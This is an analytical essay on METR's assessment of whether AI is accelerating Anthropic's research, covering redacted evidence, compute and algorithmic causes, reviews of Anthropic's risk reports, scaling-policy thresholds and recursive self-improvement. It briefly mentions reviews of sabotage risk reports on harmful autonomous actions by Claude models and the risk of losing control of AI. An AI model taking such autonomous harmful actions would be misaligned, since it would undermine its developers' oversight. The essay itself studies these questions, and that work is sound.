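Anthropic has published more about its surveys before. It disclosed that it had surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews for an August 2025 study (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Question wording and respondent numbers would hardly help a competitor train a better model, so the safety reason for secrecy is weak here. Such details also make criticism possible. METR, for example, could fault the 16-person survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

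The missing details about the Slack polls probably matter little to METR's conclusion, because METR gave the polls so little weight. The surveys by team, the code counts for research groups and the documents on autonomous work may have influenced the conclusion more, and outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted them correctly.

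## Internal data on compute, algorithms and the cause of the speed-up

A company's models may improve faster because AI helps its researchers, or because the company trains them with more computing power, hires more people or makes a lucky discovery. METR needed Anthropic's internal records to separate these causes. It saw many of them, but Anthropic redacted so much that readers can understand METR's conclusion about the cause of the speed-up better than its reasons for reaching it.

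### What the public summary retains

METR's published summary lists the kinds of data METR received and gives a few short findings that draw on them. The table shows both side by side, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

| Data METR received | Related findings in the summary |
|---|---|
| Training compute in many domains | Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR saw no sign that a shortage would stop progress within 12 months. |
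| Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning; efficiency in using compute and data | METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms or data would stop progress within 12 months. |
| Headcount, and records of which staff were behind which advances | Nothing on hiring. Causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. |
| Spending on running AI agents | Nothing on spending. AI mainly assists researchers and rarely works alone. |
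| Forecasts of a future model's results | Nothing. |

None of these findings includes a number from the underlying records. For example, readers learn that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration, but not how fast it grew.

### Ruling out training compute

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a clear acceleration at Anthropic. In a passage that uncutnews reprints, METR explains that research has diminishing returns and that progress depends on scaling up compute, so such an acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled, though they still disagreed among themselves.

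The acceleration is the best-documented step in METR's argument, because the report includes scores on Anthropic's index, even for unreleased models. METR then had to explain the acceleration, and compute was an obvious possible cause. In spring 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* named a scale-up of training compute as a likely factor behind Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic and its competitors also had more money to spend on chips. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote.

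METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Compute could still have grown enormously, but it could explain a faster pace only if it grew faster than before. If a company multiplies its training compute by four every year, compute adds about the same amount of progress each year, and that contribution is already part of the old pace.

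An outsider can partly check this step with a rough calculation. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms supply perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, and training compute and data supply the rest. Suppose that compute supplies 40%, the figure most favourable to the compute explanation, and that it used to grow fourfold a year. To double the overall pace by itself, compute would have to contribute 1.4 times the old total instead of 0.4 times, or 3.5 times as much as before. Multiplying compute by a given factor adds roughly the same amount of progress each time, so compute would have to grow by a factor of 4^3.5, or 128, each year.

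A full doubling from training compute alone was therefore implausible even without internal data, but a smaller contribution was plausible. If growth in training compute had risen from fourfold to eightfold a year, its contribution would have risen from 0.4 to 0.6, and the overall pace would have risen by a fifth. METR needed Anthropic's records to rule out such an increase, and readers have to trust METR's account of them.

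METR's statement also covers only training compute. METR lists experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas, as a separate item in its finding on bottlenecks. The summary does not rule out that Anthropic's researchers found better algorithms faster because they had many more chips for experiments, without any help from AI.

### From compute to AI

Ruling out one cause of a speed-up does not establish another, and causes that arrive together are hard to separate, as an earlier acceleration shows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, fit best on three of the four measures it examined. Those models improved about two to three times as fast as others. But within the same few months, companies had also begun to spend more compute on each answer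 and to use more reinforcement learning, so the trend alone doesn't show which change mattered most.

Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. The formula from the discussion of staff surveys, with a labour exponent of 0.5, implies that doubling the pace of progress by hiring alone would have required four times as many researchers as Anthropic's earlier growth would have given it. Raising the pace by 15% would have required only about a third more. METR had the headcount figures to compare with these estimates, but its summary does not include any.

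METR could also look for the speed-up in the algorithms. If compute and data contributed no more per year than before, and algorithms supply 60% to 80% of progress, algorithmic progress must have been about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency should show an increase of that size if METR is right. These data would be a strong check on the benchmark trend because they don't depend on the same scores. They would not show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements, but METR had the interviews, the surveys and the documents on autonomous research for that question.

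METR concluded from this evidence that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's estimate as "perhaps 80 per cent". METR called the figure uncertain and listed non-AI factors in Anthropic's research among the things it may have underweighted. Because METR reached the estimate partly by elimination, it may have attributed to AI the effects of causes it failed to measure.

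### The change since late 2025

The 80% figure applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year since the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other factors likely played a larger role in late 2025, and *The Indian Express* reports that AI's contribution grew over time.

In an April 2026 account of Mythos Preview, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

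If Anthropic was right, AI cannot have caused 80% of the extra progress over the full year. The jump at Mythos Preview accounts for two fifths to three fifths of that extra progress, by the rough estimate given earlier. AI could then have caused at most the remaining two fifths to three fifths.

AI's share could still have reached 80% by October. A discovery raises a company's scores when the company first uses it, but keeping it in later models doesn't raise them again. So the human advances behind Mythos Preview would have stopped contributing to the growth rate after a few months, while AI assistance kept speeding up each new round of work. The published evidence is consistent with this account but can't confirm it, because readers can't see what went into the later models.

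### What 80% of a doubling means

An analyst can split a doubling between AI and other causes by adding or by multiplying. In the additive version, the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, so there is one unit of extra progress. AI supplies 0.8 of it, and without AI the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace. In the multiplicative version, AI and the other causes each multiply the pace, and AI gets 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

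2 = 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15

Without AI, the company would then have moved at about 1.15 times its old pace. In its summary, METR says only that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration. CNA, Infobae and Lorica report the 80% figure but don't specify how METR divides the total.

For a doubling, the choice makes little difference. It matters more toward the top of METR's range of 1.3 to 3:

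| Total acceleration | Pace without AI, additive | Pace without AI, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

Uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up matters more than the choice of formula. If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, the pace without AI would be 1.5 or 1.41 times the baseline, depending on the formula. "Without AI" here means that the company's AI tools had stayed about as helpful as they were in the baseline period.

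The split between compute and algorithms helps determine whether Anthropic has reached its early-warning threshold. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to compute or other inputs.

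If the second condition only requires AI to be the main cause, METR's central estimates suggest that the threshold has been met, apart from the difference in baselines. If AI must double the pace of progress by itself, the estimates fall short, because AI alone accounts for an acceleration of only 1.8 times by the additive method or 1.74 times by the multiplicative one. With AI's share at 80%, total progress would have to run at 2.25 or about 2.4 times the old pace, respectively, to meet this stricter condition. Cotra, who judged that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold, discloses that she took no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

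### What could slow the research down

Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, something else could soon hold progress back. METR considered four possible bottlenecks.

Algorithmic progress could slow because researchers find the easiest improvements first. An evaluator could detect this by comparing efficiency gains with the research effort that produced them. If a company doubled its research effort and its algorithms improved no faster than before, returns would be diminishing sharply.

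Training compute could run short if a company cannot buy or power enough chips to keep scaling up its models. Even the pace of progress before the speed-up depended on growing compute, so progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

Compute for experiments becomes scarcer as AI makes researchers more productive. If a team designs four times as many experiments and gets twice as many chips, each experiment has half as much compute as before. The team can make up for this by running smaller experiments or choosing them better, but results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

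Data could limit both main phases of training. Pretraining needs large amounts of good text and other material, and reinforcement learning needs tasks hard enough for the model to learn from. METR received information on improvements in data efficiency, which reduce the number of examples needed for training.

METR saw no evidence in any of these of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding and warned that it might be missing important bottlenecks, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

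METR's finding concerns obstacles to further progress, so it doesn't by itself show that progress will accelerate. A company that met no bottleneck could keep improving its models at the present pace for a year without speeding up again. METR considers further acceleration separately, and judges that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Lorica merges the two claims when he writes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

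According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can't tell how close any bottleneck came to worrying METR, or which way METR's view moved. This redaction is easier to understand than the one for the Slack polls, because describing how Anthropic avoids a shortage of data or experiment compute could help a competitor do the same.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

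If every researcher at a company gets a good AI assistant, the company may move twice as fast from then on but never speed up again. Progress will keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement in the models speeds up the next one, even though the remaining problems keep getting harder.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents this feedback as a loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so one weak step can weaken the whole loop.

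Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% improvement in the models lets researchers do 8% more effective work, an elasticity of 0.8. Because the compute for experiments stays the same, this extra work speeds up research by only 4%, an elasticity of 0.5. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4. If the same improvement also uses up easy ideas and so slows further research by 6%, the net effect is a slowdown of about 2%, and progress can accelerate only if something outside the loop, such as more compute, speeds it up. If the product were 0.8, the feedback would speed up research by 8%, more than the 6% lost, and each improvement would speed up the next.

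*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar comparison as a "recursive reproduction number", which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress becomes harder. Improvements amplify one another when this number is above 1, much as an outbreak grows when its reproduction number is above 1. In the made-up example, the number is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, in the first case and 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, in the second.

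Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their model with existing data and estimated, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a system can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration becomes visible. A twofold acceleration therefore doesn't show whether progress is amplifying itself.

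The cause of the speed-up matters greatly for forecasts. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. If the feedback is still as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the acceleration would not compound without growth in other inputs. Their paper is only a partly independent check on METR, because its lead author, Tom Cunningham, and one co-author, Parker Whitfill, work there. The other authors come from universities and Epoch AI.

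A firmer answer would require measurements that outsiders cannot make. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists four: the strength of the feedback, how well improvements carry over into successor models, the length of a development cycle, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models within about four months, which offers a hint about the length of the cycle. But a company can develop several models in parallel, so the gap between two finished models may be much shorter than the time it took to make either.

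For the other three, an analyst would need several years of a company's records. Measuring each team's uplift as the models improved would help show how strong the feedback was. Comparing efficiency gains with headcount and experiment compute would show how fast research was getting harder, and records of which techniques survived from one model to the next would show how well improvements carried over. METR received at least some data on uplift, headcount and efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' paper is dated 15 September, six weeks before METR finished its work at Anthropic. METR's summary of that work includes no estimate of the feedback's strength.

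## Reviews of a developer's own risk report

An evaluator can also review the company's own account of its risks, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The evaluator asks for the material behind the claims and judges whether the conclusions follow, without having to measure everything again. METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research. In May 2026 it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but found the argument for it inadequate. In November it agreed with that conclusion again, but judged that Anthropic had understated its acceleration to the public.

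Reviewers often see more of a report than the public does. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions of its report on the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also received an unredacted text when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. A reviewer who has both versions can check whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one.

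### The survey behind the February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was not close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic understood AI research better than other fields and treated it as an early proxy for them. If the model could not automate AI research, it presumably could not automate research on biological weapons either.

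Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was its survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and later said they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

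METR could examine the survey more closely than other readers could. Anthropic gave METR the questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also had material from its March review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public text.

METR graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its own agreement with each claim, as the table shows.

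| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
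| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident of the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk was very low, but was not sure that the first claim implied the second.

### METR's objections

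METR called an objection significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. It defined critical issues as those likely to affect that conclusion, and found no critical issues.

METR considered it a significant issue that the survey's answer scale was too coarse. Sixteen employees who all saw a 40% chance of replacing researchers within three months would have given the same answers as sixteen who all saw a 1% chance. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, and a 40% chance would not support that. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

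METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because developers had misjudged it in METR's 2025 trial. It especially doubted that they could say how much improved scaffolding might help a model after spending little time with it. This was also a significant issue, and a finer scale would not fix it.

METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor issue. Anthropic had contacted only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. The procedure could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and chose the lowest answer. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

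The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic put ASL-4, one of its AI safety levels, in the title and told employees in the opening line that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing a minor issue and recommended more neutral wording.

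The small sample was another minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random and all of them had given the same answer, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). METR asked for a larger sample and a better description of how long each participant had used the model and what access they had.

Two of METR's significant objections concerned the argument built on the survey. One was that Anthropic had given no argument for using AI research as a proxy for other fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI and human experts in several fields. METR had not examined this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

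The other objection, which bears most directly on acceleration, is that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. If the AI's share of the work had taken two thirds of a project's time and became almost instantaneous, research would go about three times as fast, even though the AI could not replace a researcher. Anthropic's employees could therefore have answered the survey correctly while the company was already doing research much faster.

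If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's private answers helped, because they included scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and examples of the model's mistakes. But METR also relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. When a company uses a model only internally, reviewers have no record of public use, so the company's own evidence has to be stronger.

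### An original and an updated review

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the update accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In March, METR had also reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March.

The original contained two further objections. In correspondence, Anthropic had disclosed that one of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question. The company thought this person was clearly answering something different and counted the response as a no. METR considered this a significant issue. It wrote that an accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants saw a chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer.

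The other objection, a minor one, was that Anthropic's Risk Report left out the word "modest" when describing the survey, which asked what Opus 4.6 could do with modest improvements to its scaffolding. This made the result sound slightly stronger, because a model that cannot replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones.

METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and dropped them from the update. In its original summary, METR had reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. It reported none in the updated summary, though it described the removed objections in an appendix. METR recommends that readers use the original. The corrections did not affect METR's criticism of the argument, because Anthropic could fix a miscount by editing a sentence but would need a new survey to get finer answers.

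Anthropic had a general right to veto the review and could redact sensitive information from it, but did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The process was slow compared with the pace of model development. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it in May. By then, Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

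METR also recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of faster progress, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research. METR received both kinds of data when it examined the company that autumn.

### The August report in two versions

By August 2026, Anthropic had to address the speed of its research as well as whether a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's scaling policy. METR's review covers the models that existed on 15 July. Anthropic's most important models then included Mythos 5 and Model 2, which it had not released.

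Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public version on 14 August. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software and that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show a change early, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

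The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible. At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes what used to be two years of progress in one year and about six days. No method that METR used in its later assessment could distinguish the two figures. Readers of the public report, however, knew only that the factor was below 2, and could have assumed it was 1.3 or 1.5.

Readers also couldn't tell from the public wording how likely the claim was to be wrong. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 60% chance that its central estimate was too high and a 40% chance that it was too low. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then have been Anthropic's best guess, but because the estimate was close to 2, the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would have been a little under 40%.

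METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had the public and private versions of the report and other internal data, so it could compare the public wording with both the private wording and Anthropic's evidence.

The review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board, may ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not requested one for this report when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic itself invited METR to examine its claim that its models had not reached the threshold.

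### What the two versions show together

The public report did not indicate how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2. The private report gave a reasonably cautious estimate, so a reviewer who read only that report would have had little to criticize. A reviewer needed both reports to see that Anthropic expressed more certainty in public than in private.

The comparison also helps in judging whether the secrecy was justified. Anthropic could have kept the indicators behind its estimate confidential and still admitted publicly that it might have passed a factor of 2.

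A more charitable explanation for the difference is brevity. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and the company thought the true figure was probably lower still, so someone summarising that view in one sentence might well write that the factor was not yet 2. It is unclear from the two texts whether Anthropic chose the firmer wording to be brief or to reassure the public.

The two reviews together identify three discrepancies between Anthropic's public statements and the material METR saw: the employee counted as a no, the missing word "modest", and the firm statement about a factor of 2. All three made Anthropic's position look more secure than it was. But three is a small number, and METR was looking mainly for understated risks, so it was more likely to notice errors in that direction. METR also found Anthropic's February summaries of the survey and of its monitoring generally consistent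 with the information METR had received privately.

Reviewers cannot use a private report to detect mistakes that its writers made in both the private and public versions. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal August report, so they could examine the company's reasoning but not the records behind it. METR had extensive other data for the section on automated research, so it could have found evidence that Anthropic had overlooked or misread.

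### Whether the July models had crossed the threshold

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger becomes serious. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by the time it reaches the threshold to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. If the company recognises too late that it has crossed the threshold, those protections may also come too late, even if the current models are not very dangerous.

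Anthropic had some grounds for its August position. The stricter reading of the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace. An overall factor of 1.97 would have fallen short of that, and AI's share of the speed-up was probably lower in July than in October.

But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects. If an indicator already stands at 1.97 and AI's contribution is growing, one would naturally expect a factor of 2 soon. Whether that expectation was enough in July depends on how far ahead Anthropic had to look and how much weight it gave to that indicator. METR had full access, but wrote in its wider assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's both remained significantly uncertain.

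On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This narrowed the dispute about the company's current position but did not settle whether METR was right about July. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold after July, or it could have recognised in November that it had crossed months earlier.

### Anthropic's response and its promised report

Sam McCandlish responded on 5 November in the statement printed by ETV Bharat. He said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of those conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions but did not mention METR's criticism that the public August report had understated the acceleration.

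McCandlish also announced that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the speed of its AI progress "in the coming weeks". The report was to cover where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and describe new safety and security measures. Anthropic could use it to answer METR's criticism by giving its estimate for July with a range and explaining how much of the speed-up it attributed to AI. A figure for November alone would not be enough, because Anthropic's models had improved considerably in the meantime.

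## How conclusions that rest on withheld evidence are reported

In its report on Anthropic, METR gives its subjective conclusions about risk in one section, selected empirical findings in the next, and an account of the process, including Anthropic's redactions, in a third. The conclusions draw on everything METR's staff saw, but the published findings cover only part of it. METR warns, in a line that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions.

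### The overall judgement

METR concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR separately calculated a figure of 1.9 from benchmark scores, and anyone with those scores could repeat the calculation. The overall estimate is the opinion its staff formed after weighing the scores against everything else they had seen.

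METR partly fixed in advance which questions it would answer. According to uncutnews, it had published a separate article in October setting out the questions about acceleration that the public needs to understand to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The report's conclusions respond to those questions, so METR could not easily leave out an awkward one. But METR's staff had been at Anthropic since August and probably knew some of the answers when the article came out.

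Mowshowitz shortens METR's range to "CI ~1.3x-3x", where CI stands for confidence interval. METR did not call it that, and its phrase "we would not be surprised" lacks the percentage that a confidence interval requires. Because 1.3 and 3 are about equally far from 2 in proportion (2 is 1.54 times 1.3, and 3 is 1.5 times 2), one can treat them as a spread around 2 and assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true value is below 1.5 is then about 10% if METR is 95% confident in the range, 20% if it is 80% confident, and 33% if it is 50% confident.

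The range is also slightly wider than the benchmark estimate's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, even though METR had more evidence for its overall judgement. This is reasonable because the confidence interval doesn't account for doubts about the benchmark index. Neither range covers METR's doubts about broader and less well-specified tasks.

### A view held by most of the team

METR attributes the judgement to most of the staff who worked on the project, and states that considerable uncertainty and disagreement remain within the team. The team was small; Bot Mutiny reports that its effort equalled about two and a half people working full-time over the eleven weeks. If five people had each worked half-time, for example, "most" could mean three of them.

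Disclosing that the team disagreed is useful, because readers might otherwise assume that anyone who saw the evidence would reach the same conclusion. But readers also need to know what the dissenters thought. A dissenter who put the acceleration at 1.2 would think little had changed, while one who put it at 4 would think METR's warning was too mild.

The change in the METR team's views is also evidence. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, but what they saw at Anthropic persuaded most of them that there was one. In principle, a reader can use such a change to estimate how strong the hidden evidence was. Suppose the team had thought a doubling 20% likely beforehand and 70% likely afterwards. The odds would have risen from 1:4 to 7:3, about a ninefold increase. A more sceptical reader who started at 5% could apply the same increase and reach about 33% without seeing the evidence.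 METR describes its change of view in words, so readers cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

A change of mind can also reflect a poor starting point. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team was surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote. If the team had given too little weight to such published figures, part of its change of mind came from catching up with them. But METR was not alone in expecting less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

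Only a restricted team at METR could see Anthropic's confidential evidence, and it is unclear whether anyone else at METR read the full report of about 100 pages. Ajeya Cotra, who commented on the findings as a METR employee, had not seen the report. The only known readers outside the team work for Anthropic, the company being assessed, and they read it to decide what to remove. If no other METR researcher read it, nobody independent of both the project and Anthropic has checked whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

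### How METR marks what is missing

METR opens the report with a redaction summary. It states there that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. METR measures the loss by importance rather than page count, which is more helpful because deleting one key page could weaken a report more than deleting 80 pages of background. But readers can't tell from the summary whether the missing evidence would raise or lower their own estimate.

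Later in the report, METR provides a table of important evidence that it could or could not discuss, which mainly shows what kinds of evidence it had. A METR post printed by ETV Bharat describes one partly withheld analysis. The full report estimated how much of the acceleration was due to compute, data and algorithmic progress, but METR could publish only the finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers therefore cannot tell whether better algorithms supplied nearly all of the acceleration or better data supplied a large part.

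METR also describes some redactions in the text itself, so readers learn about those gaps alongside the claims they affect. For instance, where Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR had received, METR says so and gives a summary. METR acknowledges that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had told it to remove. The descriptions are therefore likely to be vaguest for the most sensitive evidence.

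METR also assures readers that the table and the other explanations cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Without this assurance, readers would have to wonder whether Anthropic had also deleted an important finding without any indication. But the assurance depends on METR's view of what mattered. An economist might consider a deleted figure crucial even if METR's staff thought it unimportant.

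METR states that its conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see. It called the redacted evidence informative but did not say that all of it supported the same conclusion, and it wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz infers that METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR's description of the evidence does not establish this.

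METR's benchmark calculation produced 1.9, and its staff's judgement after seeing all the evidence was "around twice". The hidden evidence therefore barely moved the central estimate from the benchmark figure. It may have confirmed the benchmark trend, in which case Mowshowitz is right that the full case is stronger, or it may have been mixed enough that the staff stayed close to the one clear number they had. Readers can't tell which from the public text.

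### Four criteria for judging redactions

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) went further and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. It applied four criteria to the passages that Anthropic had removed from its own report on Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares these criteria with METR's redaction summary in November, as uncutnews reprints it.

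| Criterion | Question in March | Redaction summary in November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic redact, in general terms, and how much? | A majority of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly? | METR quotes Anthropic's reason but gives no verdict on it |
| Balancing test | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | The public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal |
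| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report? | METR's conclusions depend on the missing evidence |

In March, METR could apply these criteria to each redaction because there were only five. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it thought "public safety and operational security" would have been a more accurate label for the fifth. It judged that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It still thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside.

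These verdicts are useful to readers who can't see the deleted text, because a company will nearly always describe its deletions as necessary, and a reviewer who has read them can say whether that is true. METR also corrected a label, which shows that it compared the stated reasons with the deleted passages.

The November redactions affected METR's conclusions, so they needed this kind of scrutiny more than the March redactions, which had little influence. But METR's agreement for the November assessment gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. These correspond roughly to scope and materiality. METR came close to judging balance when it wrote that the public's reliance on its judgement was far from ideal, but it described this drawback of the redactions without saying whether Anthropic's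 reasons outweighed it.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Cotra wrote the essay on her own behalf, not METR's, on 25 September, while her colleagues were still working at Anthropic, so it isn't a response to the redactions. But METR adopted her standard, "evidence transparency", in its redaction summary and conceded that its report did not meet that standard.

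An auditor can verify a claim if it is precise and there is an accepted way to test it. Cotra writes that companies' claims about whether they can keep control of advanced AI are too vague for that, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She thinks investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, before anyone tries to certify a company as safe. Readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but in her view they should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

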